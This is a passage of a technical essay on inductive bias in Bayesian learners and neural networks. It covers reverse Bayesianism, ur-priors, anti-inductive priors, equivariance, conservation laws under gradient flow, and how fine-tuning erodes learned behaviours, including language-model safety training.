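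Still, Kemp and colleagues grant that the prior at the highest level "must be specified in advance", as must the way each level generates the one below. The model assumes, for instance, that draws from a bag are independent, so it could never learn that the marbles in every bag alternate in colour. They hope to make the top level simple enough that nobody would object to it. They also point out that a conventional Bayesian could make all the same predictions from a single, more complicated prior over the bags. So the hierarchical learner, too, only conditions on data. Its expectations about bags can change completely while the joint prior over all three levels stays the same.

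Kemp and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "hypothesis space". It can mean the set of hypotheses a learner is currently considering, which may grow, or the fixed set of all belief states the learner could reach given some stream of data. The hierarchical approach helps if the truth lies in the second, larger set.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

A learner may also come across a possibility that it had never considered. Conditionalization doesn't cover this case. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. Probability should move to the new possibilities in proportion from all the old ones, so that for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B

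P_new(A)/P_new(B) = P_old(A)/P_old(B)

Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the learner discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, five of them new. Suppose the four old states each had a probability of 0.25, and the learner now gives the new ones 0.2 in total. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old states the same, so each falls to 0.20. If the learner later ruled the new consequence out, ordinary conditioning would return each old state to 0.25, which is why they call the rule "reverse Bayesianism". The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get.

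The rule also applies to possibilities the learner had thought of but considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which gave the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever a place to breed. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but assigned zero probability to a link between them. Reverse Bayesianism, unlike conditionalization, allows that probability to rise from zero.

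Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule is not correct in general. If it were, it would be an invariant for learners whose set of hypotheses grows. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are merely good friends. The new idea is evidence about the two old ones, so it is reasonable for the ratio of their probabilities to change.

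The ratio can change even if the new idea only divides up possibilities the learner already had. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You believe the cinema's owner likes things simple, so you put easy language at 80%. You also think thrillers make up three quarters of the films in easy language and a quarter of the rest. The probability of a thriller should now be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, up from 0.5, although you have learned nothing new about the film itself.

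Defenders of the rule can divide such cases into two steps. First the learner becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then it revises them by some ordinary kind of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the two steps that could count as evidence. The defence also makes the rule much weaker, because if any change in the ratios can count as a separate step, no change could violate the rule. An observer who knew that a learner follows it could then predict almost nothing about the learner's later beliefs. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. The learner must work out its new set of possibilities, and how the old ones fit into it, before any rule about ratios can apply. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some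 of the old states.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that ordinary Bayesianism needs no such addition, because the set of possibilities never grows and the learner only becomes able to make finer distinctions within it. Her example is someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. If this person had kept a probability of 0.1 for "something else", short stories could take a share of it without changing the other probabilities. Many philosophers object that nobody has any basis for choosing the 0.1. De Canson replies that this is no reason to exclude catch-all hypotheses. Even if she is right, the learner must have the catch-all from the start. The coin learner had divided all its probability between 30% and 70%, leaving none for anything else.

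### One prior behind every update

Some philosophers replace step-by-step conditioning with a rule that the learner's probabilities should always equal a single "ur-prior" conditioned on all the evidence the learner has at that time. This makes a difference when the learner loses evidence. Suppose a detective becomes certain that a suspect was in Paris, then finds out that the witness lied. Step-by-step conditioning would leave the detective certain forever. Under the ur-prior rule, the detective drops "the suspect was in Paris" from the evidence, keeps "the witness claimed that the suspect was in Paris", and recalculates the probabilities.

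Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists new theories and changing standards of theory choice among the problems that have led people to such rules. He warns that people have understood the ur-prior in different ways, and that these solve different problems. If the ur-prior is the learner's initial beliefs, it can leave out the truth like any other prior. If it represents how strongly any body of evidence supports any theory, it can cover theories that nobody has thought of yet. A physicist in 1850 would then have had an ur-prior probability for relativity but no way of knowing what it was. The ur-prior never changes on this reading, but this does little to help a learner that needs a new hypothesis.

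An observer can also easily find a single prior that explains a change of belief after the fact. Suppose someone's probability for rain jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 for no reason. The observer can invent an event that was certain to occur if rain was coming and had an 18% chance of occurring otherwise. Conditioning on this event takes 0.3 to 0.7, so the jump looks like normal learning. According to a result that goes back to Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, the same construction works for any change over a finite list of possibilities, as long as none of them rises from probability zero.

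*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) shows that the requirement is stricter for a learner with several possible future beliefs. A single conditioning model can represent all of them only if they and the learner's present beliefs satisfy a general form of van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.3, but knows they will later give it either 0.6 or 0.7, violates this principle. Almost any actual history of learning therefore fits Yudkowsky's remark, under *Inductive Bias*, that even a learner which rewrites itself has one unchanging prior. The remark is more substantive as a condition on how the learner would respond to every possible course of events, because a learner could violate that condition.

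### Whether anything has to stay fixed

Each of these accounts keeps something fixed while the rest changes, whether it is a statistician's judgement, a top-level prior, a set of ratios or an ur-prior. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that any belief has to stay fixed. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that we test beliefs against experience together, not one by one. When a prediction fails, a person can save any particular belief by changing enough of the others, and no belief is immune to revision. He included the laws of logic, and mentioned proposals to give up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. A learner that only conditionalizes can't revise all its beliefs in this way, because it can never give up one it is certain of.

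Quine liked an image from Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it, because they can never take the ship apart in dry dock. Most of the ship must hold at any moment, although no particular plank has to last the voyage. Over time, small repairs may replace all of the original timber.

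Neurath's image leaves out the skill of the sailors. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows why a skill can't be just one more plank. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles points out that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true the conclusion must be true, and so on without end. Adding premises doesn't help, because at some point a reasoner has to follow a rule and not merely agree with a statement of it.

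Keeping a belief is therefore different from keeping the procedure that revises beliefs. A logician can publish an argument against a rule of inference and still use it, and a student can recite Bayes's theorem and then ignore it when reading a test result. Likewise, a learner might permanently store the sentence "conditionalize on all evidence" with probability 1, while some other change stopped it from conditionalizing. Proving that the sentence will survive would therefore not prove that the learner will keep conditionalizing. A similar regress arises for a learner that has to approve changes to its own acceptance gate.

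### A learner that expects the past to mislead

If a learner must always use some procedure, it matters whether it can tell a good one from a bad one. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a prior that always fails, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!", since under that prior repeated failure makes another failure less likely.

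A learner whose prior is wrong can still be entirely coherent. Laplace's rule, which follows from a Beta(1, 1) prior, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the sun will rise again after n sunrises in a row. An anti-inductive learner could use 1/(n + 2) instead, so after 100 sunrises it would put the chance of another at about 1%. Before the first sunrise, its rule would have given that run of 100 a probability of about one in 10¹⁶⁰, compared with one in 101 under Laplace's rule. But its forecasts come from a consistent prior over sequences, and it conditions on every sunrise correctly. If it scores its forecasts by a proper scoring rule, it expects its own prior to do better than Laplace's, just as every learner expects its own prior to do better than any other.

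The learner's record of failure doesn't lead it to change its method either. It expects past patterns to reverse, so it takes a hundred failures in a row as a reason to expect its method to succeed next time. Someone who trusts induction because it has worked in the past is also using a method to support itself. Both would pass a test that checks only whether a learner approves of its own way of reasoning.

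The two learners do differ in what would make them change their minds. If the anti-inductive learner's forecasts began to come true, it would take that success as a reason to expect failure, and so would start to distrust its method. The inductive learner trusts its method while the method succeeds and loses confidence if it fails. Yudkowsky says he would have to start questioning induction if the future stopped resembling the past even at the most basic level and he somehow survived. This seems to be an advantage of induction, but only to someone who already thinks that success counts in a method's favour, and the anti-inductive learner would draw the opposite conclusion.

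Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would convince every possible mind. He writes that there is "no argument that you can explain to a rock", and that a listener that didn't already use modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", might be impossible to convince. He advises examining every assumption, including the principles of good reasoning, with whatever reasoning ability one now has. He distinguishes this from refusing to examine an assumption and from ordinary circular argument. A sheet of paper could say that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but there is no plausible account of how writing it could have given anyone accurate information about helium. There is such an account for the human tendency to rely on what has worked before, since natural selection would have removed creatures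 that did the reverse.

He concedes that most minds generated at random and left to become consistent with themselves would probably be wrong, and bases his argument on the fact that human minds evolved. Evolution explains why living things tend to start from roughly inductive assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions will keep working, because the evidence for evolution is about the past. Natural selection also corrected bad starting assumptions from outside, which anti-inductive creatures would not have done through their own reflection.

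Reflection can still correct a learner whose starting point is only partly bad. Yudkowsky's example is people who lose their religion. While still believers, they notice that their prayers go unanswered, and they use the ordinary habits of thought they already have to recognize this as evidence against their faith. Likewise, a learner with a poor measure of simplicity could replace it after seeing that another gives better results, provided that it takes results seriously.

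Yudkowsky would apply the same process to the methods of revision themselves. He says that if a principle of reasoning fails one's own examination, one should change it and then re-examine everything with the improved version. On this view, no procedure has to be permanent, but the learner has to use its current procedure to approve and make each replacement. A learner that starts out counting failures against its methods can therefore end up with very different ones, while the anti-inductive learner, in a world where the sun keeps rising, will keep the method it started with.

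## A neural network with a symmetry built in

The Bayesian learners in the last two sections held their assumptions as probabilities, whereas much of a neural network's bias lies in its architecture. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed activation function. Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. A loss function scores how far the outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight the other way:

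new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the step size. Gradient flow is an idealised version in which the steps are infinitely small, so the weights move continuously. Most of the theorems below are about gradient flow, and real training only approximates it.

Designers often build a symmetry into a network. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly. For example, if an equivariant network traces the outline of a cat in a photograph, shifting the photograph three pixels to the right also moves the outline three pixels to the right. If the network only outputs the label "cat", the label should stay the same. This special case is called invariance. Such a symmetry is an inductive bias because it determines how the network generalises. Even if the network has only seen cats on the left of a picture, it will also recognise them on the right.

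### A symmetry that no weights can break

Convolutional networks get their symmetry by using the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. On a ring of six pixels, for example, a filter with two weights, a and b, could output a times the pixel at each position plus b times the pixel before it. If pixel 3 is 1 and the rest are 0, the output is a at position 3 and b at position 4. If the 1 moves to pixel 4, the output is a at position 4 and b at position 5. The output shifts with the input in this way for all values of a and b. Applying the same activation function to every pixel preserves the symmetry, and so does stacking several such layers.

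Training can change only a and b, so it cannot remove the symmetry, even if the data are misleading or the loss function contains a bug. The proof doesn't depend on the training rule, because every state the network can reach has the symmetry. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, list guaranteed exact equivariance throughout training as a benefit of building a symmetry in. The guarantee covers only changes to the weights, so an engineer, or a learner that edits its own architecture, could still replace the convolutional layer with another kind. Real image networks also depart slightly from exact shift symmetry at the edges of the picture and in layers that skip pixels.

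The guarantee also holds when the symmetry is wrong for the task. A network invariant to half-turns must give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because a 9 is an upside-down 6. More labelled examples won't fix this, just as more evidence doesn't help a Bayesian who gave the truth a probability of zero.

### A symmetry that training preserves

Data augmentation is a less rigid alternative that leaves the weights free and transforms the training examples instead, for instance by rotating each photograph by a random angle and changing the correct answer to match. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, layers that start equivariant stay equivariant during training on augmented data, even without a constraint that keeps them so. In mathematical terms, the equivariant weight settings form an invariant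 set of gradient flow.

For example, a network for two-pixel images might output ax₁ + bx₂. It treats an image and its mirror image alike only if a = b. Say the weights start equal and the network trains only on the image (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1. The gradient changes a but not b, so the weights become unequal. Augmentation adds the mirror image (0, 1) with the same answer, which changes b by the same amount as a, so the weights stay equal.

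Some of the conditions concern the symmetry and the training objective:

- The transformations must form a compact group. Rotations do, but the group of all rotations and shifts of unbounded space does not.
- Training must average evenly over all the transformations. In practice, augmentation only samples them.
- The activation functions must be equivariant.
- The loss must stay the same if one transforms the output and the right answer together.

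The other two conditions concern the architecture. First, averaging any weights the architecture allows over all the transformations must give weights that it also allows. Nordenfors and colleagues call this the compatibility condition. A cross-shaped filter meets it for quarter-turns because its four rotations average to a cross, but a lopsided filter does not, because the average spreads onto pixels the filter cannot cover. Second, the numbers that training adjusts must describe the layers without stretching some directions more than others, since stretching could turn a step along the equivariant set into a step off it.

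The theorem also covers gradient descent with finite steps, but not stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Nordenfors and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks to classify handwritten digits. They first forced the layers to be equivariant under quarter-turns, then lifted the constraint and continued training on augmented data. They trained 30 networks of each of three versions. One version met both architectural conditions, one had lopsided filters, and one had stretched coordinates.

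After 50 passes through the data with full gradient descent, the version that met the conditions was about 10⁻⁷ from the equivariant set, much closer than the other two. With batches of 25 or 100 images, it stayed fairly close but levelled off around 10⁻³ away. With one image at a time, it drifted far from the set. The theorem is therefore a good guide to training with large batches, but not with very small ones.

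### Staying is not the same as returning

Nordenfors and colleagues proved that, under the compatibility condition, constrained training and augmented training have the same stationary points, where the gradient is zero, within the equivariant set. But a point that is stable when the network can only move within the set may be unstable when it can also move off it, much as a ball rolling exactly along the top of a ridge stays there until a slight push sends it down one side. Any point that is stable when the network can move off the set is also stable when it can only move within it.

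This can occur in a network with a single weight. Let the network output ax + a²x², and let the right answer be x², which is the same for x and −x. The network has this symmetry only when a = 0. It trains on x = 1 and its mirror image x = −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The average loss is then (a⁴ − a² + 1)/2, so under gradient flow

da/dt = a − 2a³

A network that starts at exactly a = 0 stays there. If a rounding error changes a to 0.001, training increases it to about 0.71 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The network then outputs 1.21 for x = 1 and −0.21 for x = −1. It has lost its symmetry, even though the data are symmetric, because an asymmetric setting fits them better.

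Nordenfors and Flinth made the equivariant set attract nearby networks by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to γ/2 times the squared distance of the weights from the set. They proved that, for any starting distance, a large enough γ makes the network approach the set exponentially fast under augmented training, provided the loss function is smooth enough. In the one-weight example, the penalty changes the equation to da/dt = (1 − γ)a − 2a³. With γ = 0.5, the weight settles at 0.5 or −0.5, so the network is still asymmetric. With γ above 1, the weight returns to 0, although the loss without the penalty is higher there.

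They tested the penalty on digit classifiers whose weights started near the equivariant set, with random noise added. With γ = 1, networks trained on augmented data stayed close to the set, while those trained on ordinary data drifted considerably. With γ = 0.0001, even the networks trained on augmented data drifted. Because the penalty measures distance from the set itself, it can counteract gradual drift.

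Nordenfors and Flinth also mention work on ensembles, in which the average output of many separately trained networks is symmetric although the individual networks need not be. In the one-weight example, small random disturbances are equally likely to send a to 0.71 or to −0.71. The average of those two networks is x²/2, which is symmetric. This method can take a lot of compute, since it requires training many networks.

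### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

Training can also preserve properties that nobody designed. The simplest two-layer network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so the loss depends on the weights only through the product w₁w₂. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. The chain rule gives a gradient of gw₂ for the first weight and gw₁ for the second, so under gradient flow

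dw₁/dt = −gw₂ and dw₂/dt = −gw₁

The rate of change of w₁² − w₂² is therefore

2w₁(−gw₂) − 2w₂(−gw₁) = 0

The difference between the squares keeps its initial value whatever the data. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses this example to introduce conservation laws, which are functions of the weights that stay constant under gradient flow for every data set.

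With finite steps the law holds only approximately. The new weights are w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ − ηgw₁. When one squares and subtracts them, the terms in η cancel and those in η² remain:

new difference = (1 − η²g²)(w₁² − w₂²)

If w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, η = 0.1 and g = 1, one step moves the weights to 1.9 and 0.8, and w₁² − w₂² falls from 3 to 2.97. If the loss is half the squared distance between w₁w₂ and a target of 1, the slope g shrinks as the error does, and the difference of squares settles at about 2.96.

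Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ, has a much larger effect in the long run. It adds −λw₁ and −λw₂ to the two equations, so the difference w₁² − w₂² after time t is its initial value times e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, it halves about every 35 units of time, or 350 steps at η = 0.1, and it keeps shrinking towards zero even after the network fits the data. A conservation law still exists in a formal sense, because e^(2λt)(w₁² − w₂²) stays constant.

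Momentum, which carries part of each step's motion over into the next, can remove these laws. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) counted the laws for two-layer networks with r hidden neurons. With ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the number falls from r to none. Without activation functions, it falls from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r − 1)/2 when r is small enough. That is from 55 to 45 for r = 10, and from 1 to 0 for r = 1, as in the example above. The remaining laws also involve how fast the weights are moving, so they no longer fix a property of the weights alone.

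### How many conservation laws there are

Many of these laws reflect ways of changing the weights without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double all the weights going into a hidden neuron and halve all those coming out. Each hidden neuron has a corresponding conserved quantity, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights.

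Marcotte and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a layer's sums) has no other independent laws. Their proof counts the directions in which different data sets could move the weights. Alternating between two directions can move the weights in a third, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by steering while driving forwards and backwards. The number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of available directions. The w₁w₂ network has two weights and, at any point, one direction of movement, so it has one law.

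They proved a similar result for two-layer networks without activation functions. The question remained open for deeper networks, although they found no laws beyond the known ones in computer calculations. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to components of current language models, including attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and mixture-of-experts layers, in which a gate sets the weight given to each of several subnetworks.

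| Component | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with GELU or SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU | Nothing |
| SwiGLU, which multiplies a SiLU branch by a linear branch | For each hidden unit, squared output weights minus squared weights of the linear branch |
| Multi-head attention | For each head, QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO, where Q, K, V and O are its query, key, value and output matrices |
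| Attention with rotary position encoding | For each pair of columns, squared query weights minus squared key weights; also VᵀV − OᵀO |
| Mixture of SwiGLU experts with a softmax gate | The SwiGLU quantities of each expert, and the sum of the gate's weight vectors |

Small changes in design can therefore remove a conservation law. GELU and SiLU have none because doubling their input does not double their output, so the rescaling that works for ReLU would change what the network computes. Rotary encoding, which marks a word's position by rotating its queries and keys, removes most of the laws that relate the two. For a head with 128 dimensions, it reduces the number of conserved quantities from the 8,256 separate numbers in QᵀQ − KᵀK to 64.

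Tran and colleagues also tested how well the laws hold in real training, using vision models trained on two image collections and language models trained on two text collections. Earlier theory had shown that, with a constant step size η, the expected error after k steps is at most proportional to η²k. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed for the same amount of training, so it halves this bound. The conserved quantities drifted roughly as the theory predicted, and larger steps produced more drift.

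The completeness proofs treat components separately and do not yet cover layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, or stacks of several attention layers. These results also do not show that the quantities stay fixed in typical language-model training, which uses optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, and usually weight decay.

### Which conserved quantities affect generalisation

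A quantity that is conserved exactly may still have no effect on how a network generalises. One example is the sum of a softmax gate's weight vectors, which stays constant because nothing in the network depends on it. Adding the same vector to every weight vector changes neither the experts' shares nor the gradients.

In the w₁w₂ network, the conserved difference affects only the speed of learning. The weights (2, 1) and (√2, √2) both double the input. Under gradient flow, the product changes at a rate of −g(w₁² + w₂²), so it initially changes 5/4 as fast with the first pair as with the second. If only one value of the product fits the data and both networks reach it, they make the same predictions.

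The difference becomes important when several solutions fit the data equally well. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a network that multiplies each part of its input by a vector of weights v, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a single weight u. The output depends only on z = uv, and gradient flow conserves u² − ‖v‖², where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then

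dz/dt = −u²G − (v·G)v

When u is large and v is small, the first term dominates and z moves straight down the gradient. When v is large and u is small, the second term dominates, and z mostly grows or shrinks along its current direction.

Suppose one such network starts with u = 10 and v = (0.1, 0), and another with u = 0.1 and v = (10, 0). Both have z = (1, 0), so they initially compute the same function. Both then train on one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 3. Any z whose entries add up to 3 fits this example. The first network ends close to z = (2, 1) and the second close to z = (3, 0). For the new input (0, 1), the first predicts about 1 and the second about 0.

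The conserved quantity is therefore part of the second network's inductive bias, along with the architecture and the starting function. Large networks usually have many weight settings that fit their training data, so similar effects are likely in practice. But the example gives no reason to think either prediction is better. A designer using the law would still have to choose a starting value that suited the task.

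Conserved properties can also affect whether training succeeds. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which generalise linear networks. Gradient flow preserves a condition under which the weights have the smallest possible overall size. They proved that, if the model can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that meets this condition is a global minimum. Training can still be very slow, because the loss can be almost flat around points that are not minima.

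### Releasing a convolutional network

In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tested what remains of a built-in bias once the architecture no longer enforces it. They converted convolutional networks into fully connected ones partway through training. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer can depend on every unit in the layer before. Such a network can reproduce any convolutional network if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the filters at each position. The conversion therefore did not change what a network computed, but afterwards training could adjust every weight separately.

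The researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers for 150 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and it reached about 72% accuracy on test images. They saved copies before and during training, converted each into a fully connected network, and trained it for another 100 passes without the convolutional constraints. For comparison, they trained an ordinary fully connected network of the same size from random weights. They report its accuracy as about 55% in one part of the paper and 57.5% in another.

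The copy converted before any training reached about 62.5%. It had never trained as a convolutional network, so its advantage came entirely from starting with convolutional weights. Copies converted after about 20 passes did best and were more accurate than the fully trained convolutional network. Those converted near the end of training stayed at about the convolutional network's accuracy, since they already fitted the training data and had little left to learn.

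d'Ascoli and colleagues measured how far the released networks had moved by comparing the size of the weights outside the original filter areas with the size of all the weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. This ratio started at zero and never exceeded 8%, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. The weights inside the filter areas also changed little, so the filters at different positions remained similar. Networks released earlier moved further, and accuracy fell towards the ordinary network's level once they had moved far enough.

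The new weights classified images poorly on their own, but they improved accuracy when combined with the filters, most of all in the networks released at intermediate times. Pictures of these weights show silhouettes of objects, which suggests that the networks had begun to compare whole images with stored templates. The networks had kept most of the convolutional bias and added something that a convolutional layer could not represent.

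The 97% figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Most of the weights in a fully connected network lie outside the filter areas, and the ordinary network started with random values in all of them, so its percentage was high before it learned anything. The released networks also trained with a step size ten times smaller than the original convolutional network's, which may have helped keep them close to their starting points. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what step size would be fair. They found similar results with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, and with a larger network on images in 100 categories.

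The theorem of Nordenfors and colleagues doesn't explain this persistence, because d'Ascoli and colleagues did not augment their data. The exact convolutional structure disappeared as soon as the new weights began to change. The network stayed close to that structure only because training on the same images did little to push it further away. Training on a different task could push it much further.

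### Building a symmetry in or learning it from data

The networks in the 2019 experiment were tiny by present standards, so their performance is mainly of historical interest. With far more data and computing power, designers can consider letting a large network learn a symmetry instead of building it into the architecture. Protein structure prediction has prominent examples of both approaches. Nordenfors and Flinth cite AlphaFold 2 as an equivariant model with state-of-the-art results, and its successor AlphaFold 3 as a successful use of data augmentation. The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much either approach contributed. But AlphaFold 3's success suggests that a leading system can rely on augmentation for a symmetry that its designers might once have built in.

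In theory, each approach has benefits. Constraining the layers makes more of the equivariant stationary points stable, which strengthens the bias, but the constrained network may get stuck at one that is a poor solution. A free network can leave the equivariant set and may find a better solution elsewhere, though Nordenfors and colleagues point out that it may never return. The convolutional networks that improved after release show that leaving can help, at least on a small scale. Nordenfors and Flinth's 2025 experiment used networks with only two convolutional layers, and they call for experiments on larger networks to see whether augmentation with a penalty can achieve lower test error than built-in equivariance.

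An equivariant network keeps its symmetry even if later training uses only upright photographs, so its outputs for rotated photographs will still correspond to its outputs for upright ones. A network that learned the symmetry from augmented data can lose it if training continues without the augmentation. This difference would remain even if the two approaches proved equally accurate.

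## A trained model that is trained further

A convolutional network keeps its symmetry because no setting of its weights can break it. Most of what a trained model has learned lacks that protection. A language model's tendency to answer honestly, for example, exists only in the values of its weights, and further training can change all of them. Whether the tendency lasts depends on how the new training changes the weights, and the people doing the training often measure only the model's performance on the new data.

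### A clue that stops mattering

In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) studied a case small enough to measure directly what is lost. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which reinforcement learning adjusts to earn more reward. Each episode begins with a clue that shows which of two situations the agent is in. During a delay, the agent must match random signals unrelated to the clue. It then sees a final screen that looks the same in both situations and must choose the action that fits the clue. It can do this reliably only if its network has kept the clue in memory.

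The behavioural distance d measures how much the clue affects the final choice:

d = sum over actions of |P(action after clue 0) − P(action after clue 1)|

Suppose a policy chooses "left" with probability 0.95 after one clue and 0.05 after the other, and otherwise chooses "right". The probability of each action differs by 0.9 between the two clues, so the policy's distance is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A policy that ignores the clue has a distance of 0, and the maximum is 2.

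Galozy first trained policies with both situations equally common until the distance exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one situation making up 98% of episodes. Over ten runs, the distance fell to an average of 1.37. Reward on the new mix stayed close to its maximum, but the policies did much worse when the proportions were reversed. With two actions, a policy that is always right in the common situation is right in the rare one with probability equal to half the distance, here about 68%. It would fail in 32% of the rare episodes but only 0.6% of all episodes, so its average reward would hardly change.

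| Share of the common situation in later training | Average final distance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 80% | 1.91 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 96.5% | 1.52 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

The second stage also cut the reward for a correct final choice from 5 to 1, which could have weakened the memory by itself. But the 60% runs had the same reward cut and lost almost nothing, so the skewed mix is probably the main cause. Networks with four times as many memory units ended at about the same distance, with more variation between runs.

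Galozy's theorem gives a condition under which training must reduce the distance. Let J₀ and J₁ be the expected rewards in the common and rare situations, and let δ be the rare situation's share. Training then tries to increase

J = (1 − δ)J₀ + δJ₁

Consider the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the distance fastest. Suppose that moving in this direction raises J₀ at a rate of at least k, where k is positive, and that J₁ can't change faster than L in any direction. The total reward then rises at a rate of at least (1 − δ)k − δL. This is positive if

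δ < k/(k + L)

When the condition holds, a small enough step of gradient ascent on J reduces the distance. With k = 1 and L = 4, the condition holds if the rare situation makes up less than 20% of episodes. At 10%, the rate is at least 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At 30%, the bound is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the theorem no longer applies, although the distance might still fall. At 2%, the condition holds if k is more than L/49.

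The theorem applies only locally, because k and L describe the slopes at one setting of the weights and can change at the next. It also assumes that k is positive, meaning that losing the distinction helps in the common situation, which won't always be true. Galozy measured the slopes during training and found that their net effect was to reduce the distance, though the decline slowed and the distance levelled off well above zero.

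A similar gap between performance and retained structure has appeared in robotics. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model to control a robot and examined it every 5,000 steps. Success on tasks like those in training rose almost continuously, while a measure of the semantic structure inherited from pretraining fell early and never regained its original level of about 63%. Success on altered tasks rose and then fell, closely following that measure, though the comparison covers only six checkpoints.

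### Whether language models return to their pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when they are trained further.

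The theorem is about a model that fits a large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a still smaller third set. As the third set grows, the fit to the other two gets worse, and it worsens faster for the alignment set by roughly the ratio of the two sets' sizes. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens about a thousand times as fast. But the proof treats all three sets as one collection that the model compresses, so their order makes no difference. Real models are trained on them one after another, and the theorem doesn't show that the same ratio holds in that case.

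In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to about 0.1. This evidence is indirect, because the two directions use different answers and the earlier ones may have been easier to predict.

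In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first but lost this tendency faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Some reversal was inevitable because the second stage taught the opposite of the first. A pull towards pretraining would show more clearly if the later data had nothing to do with sentiment.

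In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave models safety training with data sets that ranged from answers in one fixed template to answers in many styles, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. The models trained on narrower safety data lost their safe behaviour faster, even when they started at the same level of safety.

Their theory splits each change in behaviour into a pull from the new data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's present behaviour. In the simplest version, let p be the probability of a desired answer, and let c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated the model's desired and undesired answers are. The rebound is

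−p c₊ + (1 − p) c₋

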